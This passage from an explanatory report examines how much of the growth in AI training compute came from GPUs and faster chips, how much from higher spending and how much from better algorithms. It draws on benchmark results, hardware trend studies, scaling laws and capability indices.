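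The comparison is imperfect because the figures for CPUs came from Google's earlier papers and the networks differed slightly. Stanford's first GPU code reached only 300 gigaFLOP/s per chip. The group raised this to between 700 and 900 by arranging the units in blocks that shared the same inputs, which turned the work into ordinary matrix products. One of the paper's six authors worked at NVIDIA. Another, Andrew Ng, had also helped develop Google's system, which makes it less likely that the paper misrepresented either side.

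GPUs helped here mainly by fitting the work into a few machines, so that less data had to travel between them. Faster chips cannot explain most of the saving. If each of Google's 16,000 cores had matched a core of Intel's tuned Core i7, together they would have reached about 380 teraFLOP/s, while the 12 GPUs reached about 10. Google's system should then have been almost 40 times faster, yet both took days, so its cores must have spent most of their time waiting or running inefficient code. Communication was an obvious cause. Coates and colleagues estimate that copying one gigabyte of parameters between machines over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU can process a training image in milliseconds. They linked their servers with InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network.

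The same group also trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on 16 servers in about three days. GPUs had made a network of this size practical to train, but it did worse than the smaller one. Its best units recognised faces with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and cats with 69.4%, compared with 73.0%.

### When the method changes too

A CPU can beat a GPU if it runs a better algorithm. *SLIDE* (Chen et al., 2019) demonstrated this on networks that recommend products. Such a network may need an output unit for each of hundreds of thousands of products, although only a few are relevant to any one customer. SLIDE uses locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts units with similar parameters in the same group. For each example, the program looks up the group that matches the input and calculates only the units in it, which skips nearly all the multiplications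 an ordinary program would perform.

SLIDE running on a 44-core CPU trained more than 3.5 times faster than TensorFlow, Google's standard neural network software, running on a top NVIDIA GPU. It was also more than ten times faster than TensorFlow on the same CPU. These figures imply that the GPU was about three times faster than the CPU when both ran TensorFlow, which is similar to the gap Intel reported in 2010. The better algorithm therefore sped up training more than the GPU did.

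Intel had an interest in this work too, since some of its employees wrote the paper with researchers at Rice University. Even so, the first version may have understated what CPUs could do. *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) describes how shorter number formats, instructions that process several numbers at once, and other changes made the program two to seven times faster on the same hardware.

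SLIDE helps most when a layer is very wide and few of its units matter for any one example, but language models do most of their computation in other kinds of layers. Its lookups also read from scattered places in memory, which GPUs handle poorly. Developers of language models already had a way to skip work that suits GPUs better. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many large blocks of parameters, and each block is an ordinary matrix. This is probably one reason sparse methods did not bring developers back to CPUs.

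A comparison can also overstate a GPU's speed advantage when the algorithm changes along with the hardware. Raina and colleagues also tested sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. They wrote a new GPU algorithm that adjusts all the blocks' weights in parallel, and compared it with an older CPU program. The GPU was 5 to 15 times faster, but some of that gain may have come from the new algorithm.

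### Timed training in 2025 and 2026

Companies now time their newest chips with MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the benchmark measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Without that target, a company could gain speed by using number formats so short that the model learned badly. Each company chooses how many chips to use and tunes its own software, so the system with the fastest time does not necessarily have the fastest chips.

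The clearest recent comparison uses the same number of chips to train the same model, DeepSeek-V3. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, 1,024 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs reached the target in 4.14 minutes. The same number of GB300s, the previous generation, took 8.03 minutes, according to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report that took the figures from NVIDIA. The Rubin GPUs were therefore 1.94 times as fast, which fits the claim of "up to 2x" by NVIDIA (2026). The GB300 generation first appeared in MLPerf a year earlier, so speed per chip almost doubled in a year.

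Comparisons between rounds are less reliable because software improves too. In *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Schilling credits software with gains of about 20% for AMD and 20% to 85% for NVIDIA on unchanged hardware.

Adding chips also shortens the time, but with diminishing returns. NVIDIA used ten times as many GB300s (10,240) to cut the DeepSeek-V3 time to 1.38 minutes, a 5.8-fold improvement. Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs but also specialise in matrix arithmetic, show a similar pattern. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 TPUs made training 1.92 times faster, which Google reports as 96% efficiency. With 8,192 TPUs, training took 1.70 minutes and efficiency fell to 74%.

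A record training time can improve without better chips if more of them are used. In November 2025, NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, to the benchmark's target in 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs. By June 2026, its best time was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. The time fell by 29%, but the total GPU time rose from 51,200 to 57,900 GPU-minutes. The 2025 result was 2.7 times faster than the previous record. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes this to using twice as many GPUs and to faster training on each one through 4-bit numbers. Each GPU therefore trained about 1.35 times faster.

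MLCommons replaces its test models as the industry moves to larger ones. It added the Llama test in the first round of 2025. *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, Genkina's article in IEEE Spectrum, described it as the most demanding test so far. The magazine later reported that the best time on each new language-model test was at first longer than the best time reached on the test it replaced. Better systems then brought the time down until the next model arrived. This suggests that models were growing faster than hardware was improving.

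The pattern did not hold in 2026. MLCommons (2026) added two tests in June, and on the larger one, DeepSeek-V3, the best time in its first round was 2.02 minutes, less than a third of Llama's in the same round. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token, it needs about a tenth of Llama's arithmetic per token, so parameter counts had become a poor guide to the amount of work. A test lasting minutes also covers only a small part of the training such a model normally needs, so MLPerf times cannot show how fast whole training runs are growing.

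### What a one-time speed-up is worth

Switching from CPUs to GPUs gave researchers a large gain, but they could make the switch only once. To compare it with steady growth, one can ask how long that growth would take to produce the same gain. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, it reaches a factor of s after

years = ln s / ln g

The table applies this to doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, and to Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

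| GPU speed-up | Source of the figure | Years at Moore's law | Years at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Lee and colleagues, average | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 3.9 | Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | Raina and colleagues, network with patches | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 | Ciresan and colleagues, 2011 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| 73 | Raina and colleagues, largest network | 12.4 | 2.7 |

A researcher who switched from a CPU to a GPU and trained 10 to 50 times faster could gain the equivalent of 7 to 11 years of progress at the pace of Moore's law. This fits the sudden increase in network size around 2009. Raina and colleagues list earlier deep belief networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, while their own largest had 96 million, at least 25 times as many. The switch can also help explain why AlexNet appeared in 2012 and not several years later.

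The 50-fold gain cannot explain the growth that followed. At five times a year, training compute grows more than 15,000-fold in six years, and a 50-fold gain accounts for less than two and a half years of that growth. The developers of the largest models had also switched to GPUs or TPUs long before 2020. Later chips were faster still, but the gains were smaller. At the same growth rate, the 1.94-fold gain from GB300 to Rubin accounts for about five months of growth, and it took NVIDIA about a year. The rest of the growth had to come from more chips or longer training runs.

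## Chip datasheets, prices and records of training runs

Faster chips account for only part of the growth in training compute, and estimates of how large that part is depend on how quickly chips have improved. Studies based on manufacturers' datasheets have found doubling times from under one year to more than four. They disagree mainly because they compare different number formats and sets of chips, and because some measure speed per chip and others speed per dollar.

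### How fast the chips improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted each quantity Y to an exponential curve

Y = α × e^(βt)

where t is the year of release, so that Y multiplies by e^β each year. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.484, which gives growth of 62.3% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. The group repeated the exercise for a smaller set that contained only the fastest GPU of each year.

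| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, fastest GPUs | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 | 57.8% | 1.52 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 | 29.8% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 | 29.6% | 2.68 |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% | 3.39 |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 8.45 |

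The fastest GPUs improved more quickly than the rest, but their prices and power consumption also rose more quickly. The top model drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Across the GPUs for which the group found a release price, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years, and 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31.3% a year, doubling about every two and a half. Speed per dollar therefore roughly kept pace with Moore's law, while the speed of a single GPU grew faster.

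The price data are the weakest part of the study. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations. The GPU speeds in the study are also theoretical peaks, reached at a clock speed that a GPU can sustain only briefly before it overheats.

### Huang's law

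Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, has claimed faster progress than this. In a 2022 study of GPU prices, Epoch AI quotes his original wording of what became Huang's law, a "25x improvement every 5 years", which is a doubling every 1.08 years. By 2024, NVIDIA was presenting a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 teraFLOP/s for the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 teraFLOP/s for the B200 of 2024.

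Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this newer version of Huang's law implies growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. They object that the first speed is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise. The B200's figure also assumes that the chip can skip zeros. The highest growth rate in their data is 73% a year, for 16-bit speed with zeros skipped, which is just over half the rate implied by Huang's law.

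Number formats explain only part of the difference. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so the B200 should reach about 2,500 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits without skipping zeros. That is still 132 times the speed of the P100, or growth of 84% a year. Much of the rest comes from starting with the P100, which belonged to the last generation before NVIDIA added tensor cores. If the comparison begins a year later with the V100, at 125 teraFLOP/s, the gain is 20-fold in seven years, or 53% a year. Huang's law therefore includes two large gains that NVIDIA cannot easily repeat, one from adding tensor cores and one from cutting the number of bits from 16 to 4.

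### Why earlier studies found 2.3 years

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reported slower progress than the MIT group did. It covered 47 chips that AI researchers had commonly used since 2010, including Google's TPUs, and found that their 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. Another 1,948 GPUs, few of them common in AI research, improved at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI later found that 16-bit speed also doubled every 2.3 years.

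Both results leave out tensor cores, which Epoch AI treated as a separate improvement. On average, tensor cores made a chip about eight times faster at 16 bits than its ordinary cores were at 32 bits. The 2023 study had data on only eight chips with tensor cores and gave no growth rate for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead join the two series, switching to tensor-core speed once a chip has tensor cores. They argue that both kinds of core share limited space on the chip, so NVIDIA can add more of one by including less of the other.

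Epoch AI's rate, a doubling every 2.3 years, multiplies speed by about 227 over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025. If tensor cores add a single eightfold gain during that period, the total rises to about 1,800. That is equivalent to a doubling every 1.66 years, which is very close to the MIT group's 32-bit figure. The choice of chips also contributes to the difference between the two estimates, and the MIT researchers criticise Epoch AI for giving rarely used chip models as much weight as common ones.

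The faster rate seems to better describe what AI developers gained, because they did move their work to tensor cores. But it is a poor guide to the future, since they could make that move only once. One doubling in the MIT group's 16-bit series also came from switching to shorter numbers. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and could handle 16-bit numbers only by emulating them in software, so the group reasonably used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates.

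The two groups' estimates are much closer for speed per dollar. For 32-bit arithmetic, the MIT researchers find growth of 31% a year and Epoch AI finds 30%. For 16-bit arithmetic, the figures are 41% and 30%. NVIDIA's prices rose along with the speed of its chips, so its customers paid for part of the improvement.

### What a dollar buys

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one fast chip or several slow ones, so speed per dollar matters more for training compute than speed per chip. The 2022 study by Epoch AI lists earlier estimates of how long speed per dollar takes to double, ranging from 1.5 to 4.4 years. One of these, from 2019, found 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3.0 at 16 bits, and 1.8 at 16 bits when it counted instructions that multiply and add in a single step.

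In Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 of these GPUs that AI researchers had used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from laboratories spending more to get better GPUs, and preferred 2.5 years as its estimate of the underlying trend.

These studies count each model once, whether its manufacturer sold a thousand or a million. A newer measure from Epoch AI gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent the most on. For each quarter since the start of 2023, it is

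performance per dollar = combined speed of all AI chips sold ÷ total spent on them

with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, to keep short number formats from inflating the result. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations. A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would get the same score.

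The measure rose by 49% a year between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. The increase was very uneven. The following table, calculated from Epoch AI's sales data, sets the value of an H100 at its 2025 price to 1. Blackwell here means the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Total spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar |
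|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023, fourth | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024, second | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024, fourth | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025, second | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025, fourth | 60.1 | 79% | 2.33 |

Until mid-2024, buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, and performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the end of 2025 most had switched, and performance per dollar rose by less than 3% in the last quarter.

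The series covers only twelve quarters and includes only one full change of chip generation. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. Fitting a curve to all twelve quarters gives a rate of 49%, whereas comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%. If the series had ended in mid-2024, it would have shown hardly any progress.

A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the higher figure. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as many bit-operations per second. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or again 49% a year. But the factor of 200 seems to depend on 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU in the GB300, at 14,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits (56 quadrillion bit-operations per second) and only 4,500 at 8 bits (36 quadrillion).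 For a developer who trains at 8 bits, the gain per dollar since the P100 is closer to 24-fold, or 42% a year.

Prices add uncertainty. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips, although customers pay different amounts. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its profit. This helps explain why Google's TPU v6e scores two and a half times as high as the GB300. The measure also covers only the purchase of the chips, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a public dataset based on Epoch AI's figures. According to its notes, that dataset excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

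### Counting the arithmetic in training runs

In 2018, OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems in two ways. If a paper described the network in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, they multiplied

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3

The 2 × 3 is the same factor of 6 as in the rule for language models. The product is just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

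If a paper lacked these details, OpenAI estimated the compute from the hardware and training time. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 teraFLOP/s. Assuming that the GPUs ran at 33% of their peak, OpenAI estimated 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The two methods sometimes agree less closely. For a 2016 project that automatically searched for good network designs, the hardware method gave almost 50% more than the count.

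By this estimate, training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11-fold a year. OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012 and found that compute doubled about every two years in that period, close to Moore's law.

OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three for the systems after 2012. Errors of that size have little effect on the growth rate, because the 300,000-fold increase is more than 18 doublings. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 3.4. The choice of systems has a much larger effect. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and used most of its compute to simulate games for training data. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI calls it and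 its predecessor AlphaGo Master outliers that "single-handedly warp the trend".

Later counts included more systems and found slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers about 120 milestone systems, gives a doubling time of 17 to 29 months before the rise of deep learning around 2010, and 4 to 9 months afterwards. Epoch AI's website summary of its own paper narrows the second range to 5 or 6 months. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used three times as much data and reported several rates, depending on the models included. It defines "frontier" models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

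| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2017 | about 11× | 3.4 |
| Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 |
| Frontier models | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 |
| Frontier models without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 |
| Frontier models with the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 |
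| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 |

The two AlphaGo systems make growth look faster before 2018, because they come at the end of that period, and slower afterwards, because they come at the start of the next. The 9.5-fold rate for language models is also misleading as a long-term trend, because in 2017 language models were much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds, and they grew unusually fast until they caught up in about 2020.

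Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown around 2018 to the longer time needed to set up large clusters. Until then, researchers had been using far less computing power than was available, so they could enlarge their experiments quickly by adding a few GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large clusters built for the purpose.

Epoch AI also tested whether growth of 4× to 5× a year could have predicted the training compute of later models. GPT-3, the largest language model of mid-2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4× a year would give 1 × 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and growth of 5× would give 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25. The test is slightly biased toward a good match, because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have predicted growth of between 3× and 7× a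 year.

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The largest training run it lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.3× a year, in the lower part of that interval.

### When developers disclose nothing

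The leading companies no longer say how large their models are or how much text they train them on, so others cannot count the operations. Outsiders can still use the hardware method if they know the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. When a developer has not disclosed these details, Epoch AI relies on credible third-party reports.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company trained a model on 20,000 A100s for 100 days. At 35% of the A100's peak 16-bit speed, the training compute is

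20,000 × (312 × 10^12) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.35 = 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The percentage is a guess. According to Epoch AI, AI training typically reaches between 20% and 70% of peak speed, so the result in this example could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the newspaper had everything else right. The newspaper's other figures may also be wrong, because a company may use only some of its chips for a given model, and reporters may confuse the final training run with the experiments before it.

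Such errors matter less for the growth rate than for any single model. If compute truly grows 5× a year for five years, the total increase is 3,125-fold, and overestimating the last model by a factor of two would raise the apparent rate only to 5.7×. A bias shared across models would be more serious. For instance, if companies have learned to run their chips closer to peak speed, an analyst who always assumes the same percentage of peak will underestimate growth. Epoch AI found that this percentage grew slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, among 22 models with data.

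### Dividing the growth between money and better chips

Training compute equals the money spent on a training run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI reports on its AI trends dashboard that training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. The product of these rates is 5.2× a year, close to the 5× Epoch AI finds for training compute.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the growth is its share of the sum:

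money: ln 3.5 ÷ (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 ÷ 1.65 = 76%

better chips: ln 1.49 ÷ (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 0.40 ÷ 1.65 = 24%

About three quarters of the growth therefore comes from higher spending and one quarter from better chips. Over six years, these rates would multiply spending by about 1,800 and performance per dollar by 11. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about 2012 to 2017, crediting mainly researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

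The share of growth due to better chips depends on the measure of improvement. The next table shows how much of a fivefold yearly growth each rate above would explain.

| Measure of chip improvement | Growth per year | Share of 5× growth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, speed per dollar, without tensor cores | 1.30× | 16% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed per dollar | 1.41× | 21% |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 1.49× | 25% |
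| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed per chip | 1.62× | 30% |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending, upper limit | 1.66× | 31% |
| Huang's law, 2024 version | 2.38× | 54% |

The share exceeds a third only under Huang's law, where 4-bit operations count as equal to 16-bit ones. Even then, almost half of the growth would have to come from other sources.

The cost figure is less certain than the chip figures. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs of up to 45 models in three ways and found that costs had grown by a factor of only two to three a year over the previous eight years. Epoch AI puts the rate at 2.4× a year, charging each training run for the share of the cluster's value it used up. For example, a three-month run on a $400 million cluster that lasts four years is charged $25 million. About half the cost is for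 GPUs, and the rest is for other hardware and energy.

Using 2.4× instead of 3.5× for annual growth in spending reduces spending's share of the growth in training compute. The training compute of frontier models grew by about 4.2× a year after 2018, and ln 2.4 is 61% of ln 4.2. The other 39% is an upper estimate for better chips, because it also includes anything else that makes a calculation cheaper, such as keeping the chips busier. Spending still contributes more than better chips, but by a smaller margin than in the simple split.

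Epoch AI has also divided the growth by physical quantities, which avoids prices altogether. For leading models since 2018, it estimates the following yearly growth:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

Faster chips again account for about a quarter (27%), but this agreement is partly a coincidence. Faster chips usually cost more, so some of that share is higher spending. If prices per chip rose by 14.8% a year, as they did in the MIT data, the 1.41× annual gain in speed would be only about 1.23× per dollar.

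The contribution from longer runs is surprisingly large, given Asterisk's argument in 2023 that training time had little room left to grow. Both can be true, because growth of 1.53× a year turns a one-week run into a three-month run in six years. That pace is hard to sustain, since another six years of it would produce runs of more than three years. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, the other two factors would together give growth of 2.4× a year.

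The simple split of compute growth between spending and better chips also combines figures from different periods. The figure for training compute covers the years since 2020, while the one for performance per dollar covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's dashboard gives no period for the cost figure. Between 2023 and mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, so almost all growth in compute must have come from spending. During the switch to Blackwell, better chips would have contributed far more than a quarter of the growth.

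Price-performance also understates hardware's contribution. Nobody could have trained a language model on 20,000 GPUs joined by the slow connections of 2012, at any budget. Faster links and larger memories made it worthwhile to buy so many chips, but FLOP/s per dollar measures neither. The split by logarithms counts the extra chips as spending, although part of the credit belongs to the engineers who made it possible to use them together.

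The effects of spending and chip quality are also hard to separate, because companies spent more partly because better chips had made larger models possible and those models had proved useful. If performance per dollar had risen by 49% a year from 2020 to 2026, a training run that cost $500 million in 2026 would have cost about $5.5 billion on 2020-quality chips. Few companies would have paid that much, so without better chips training compute would probably have lost more than a quarter of its growth. Without higher spending, training compute would have grown only about 11-fold in those six years, compared with almost 16,000-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

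## Studies that separate added compute from better algorithms

As training compute grew, developers also changed their network designs, training procedures and data. To find out how much of the progress came from compute, researchers have to estimate how much the models would have improved without these changes. Computer scientists were already arguing about this in the 1970s, but they had very little data.

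### Machines or ideas

In 1976, Hans Moravec, then a Stanford student, argued that AI needed about a million times more processing power. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that year in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. He also thought the computers of the day could reach that level if programmed well enough.

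McCarthy argued in his notes that if Moravec lacked only speed, he could have demonstrated a solution by waiting. Moravec estimated that a brute-force program needed about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one picture of 1,000 × 1,000 points, and he had already used several times that much computer time. The argument works well for programs that somebody already knows how to write, but less well for programs that learn, because a training run that takes a month on modern hardware would take more than 80,000 years on a machine a million times slower. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

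In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) returned to the subject with more evidence, arguing that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get faster machines. After three decades at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year from 1990 and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs began to read text and recognise speech well enough for everyday use. Chess programs had access to the largest machines throughout, and they improved steadily from the 1950s until one beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec credited this progress to a few good ideas, stored openings and endgames, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

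In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of examples. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because progress in those areas seemed to depend on computing speed. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was how much a program knew, and faster machines might do little for those problems. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" in current circumstances, but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of computing power.

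Moravec then sketched a model in which the cost of computing halves every year. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million machines have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could do the necessary trial and error. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a production function, a formula for how much progress a given mix of researchers and machines yields. Economists have since tried to supply one.

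Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took a position close to Moravec's in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, but that simpler methods able to use more computation, mainly search and learning, had eventually done better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton based his argument on his reading of history, not on measurements. Search and learning also needed good algorithms, so his examples show that some ideas benefit more from compute than others, not that ideas matter little.

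A single H100 GPU now performs about a billion times as many operations per second as a 1-MIPS computer, which is the increase McCarthy imagined. But the programs that run on it rely on many ideas developed after 1976, so the outcome does not show who was right.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can measure the effect of compute directly by training many models with the same method and different amounts of compute. They summarise the results in scaling laws, which predict a model's error. For language models the error is called the loss, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022, a group at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann published a widely used law, named Chinchilla after one of its models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it as

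loss = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. More parameters shrink the first term and more data the second. The 1.69 remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

For the earlier example of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the loss is 0.083 + 0.084 + 1.69 = 1.86. The model's average uncertainty about each token is then about the same as in a choice among e^1.86 = 6.4 equally likely tokens. Even for a perfect model, the number would be e^1.69 = 5.4.

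If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the part of the loss above 1.69 is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute reduces this part of the loss by 30%. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, or 2.8 years of growth at 5× a year. Scaling laws are probably the clearest evidence that added compute improves models, because researchers deliberately vary the compute and keep the method fixed. But they predict the loss, and we can't infer from a lower loss which tasks a model will be able to do.

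The benefit of compute also depends on knowing how to divide it between model size and training data. In 2020, a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published an earlier scaling law, which recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and little on more data. By that rule, the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would go into a model with 4.6 trillion parameters and only 230 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.98 for such a model. With the division that the Chinchilla law recommends, a developer could reach the same loss with almost 40 times less compute.

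### The faster pace since 2024

To follow what models can do, researchers need a measure that lasts longer than a single test, since new models often reach the top scores on a test within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study. They fitted the formula

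expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it.

The group fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they didn't take the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. To fix the scale, the group gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 would score 26%. The ECI is a rescaled version of this capability number.

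In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, a few months before those models appeared. It also notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

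Growth in training compute does not explain this jump. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so steady fivefold growth each year should add the same number of points each year. Epoch AI's estimates do not show the growth rate of compute doubling in 2024. A change of method is a better explanation.

However, reasoning models also need a lot of hardware. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering uses about ten times as much computation per question, and reinforcement learning requires it to write many such answers during training. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more compute in the initial training on text. In 2010, few researchers could have afforded to run the method at a useful scale. The jump is therefore evidence that training compute isn't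 the sole driver of progress, but it is much weaker evidence against the importance of chips.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. The tests behind the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models do best. When Ho and colleagues tried their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold acceleration, slightly below the twofold threshold they had set. Because the leading companies stopped publishing their training compute, an unnoticed increase in 2024 could account for part of the change.

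### Crediting algorithms with the rest

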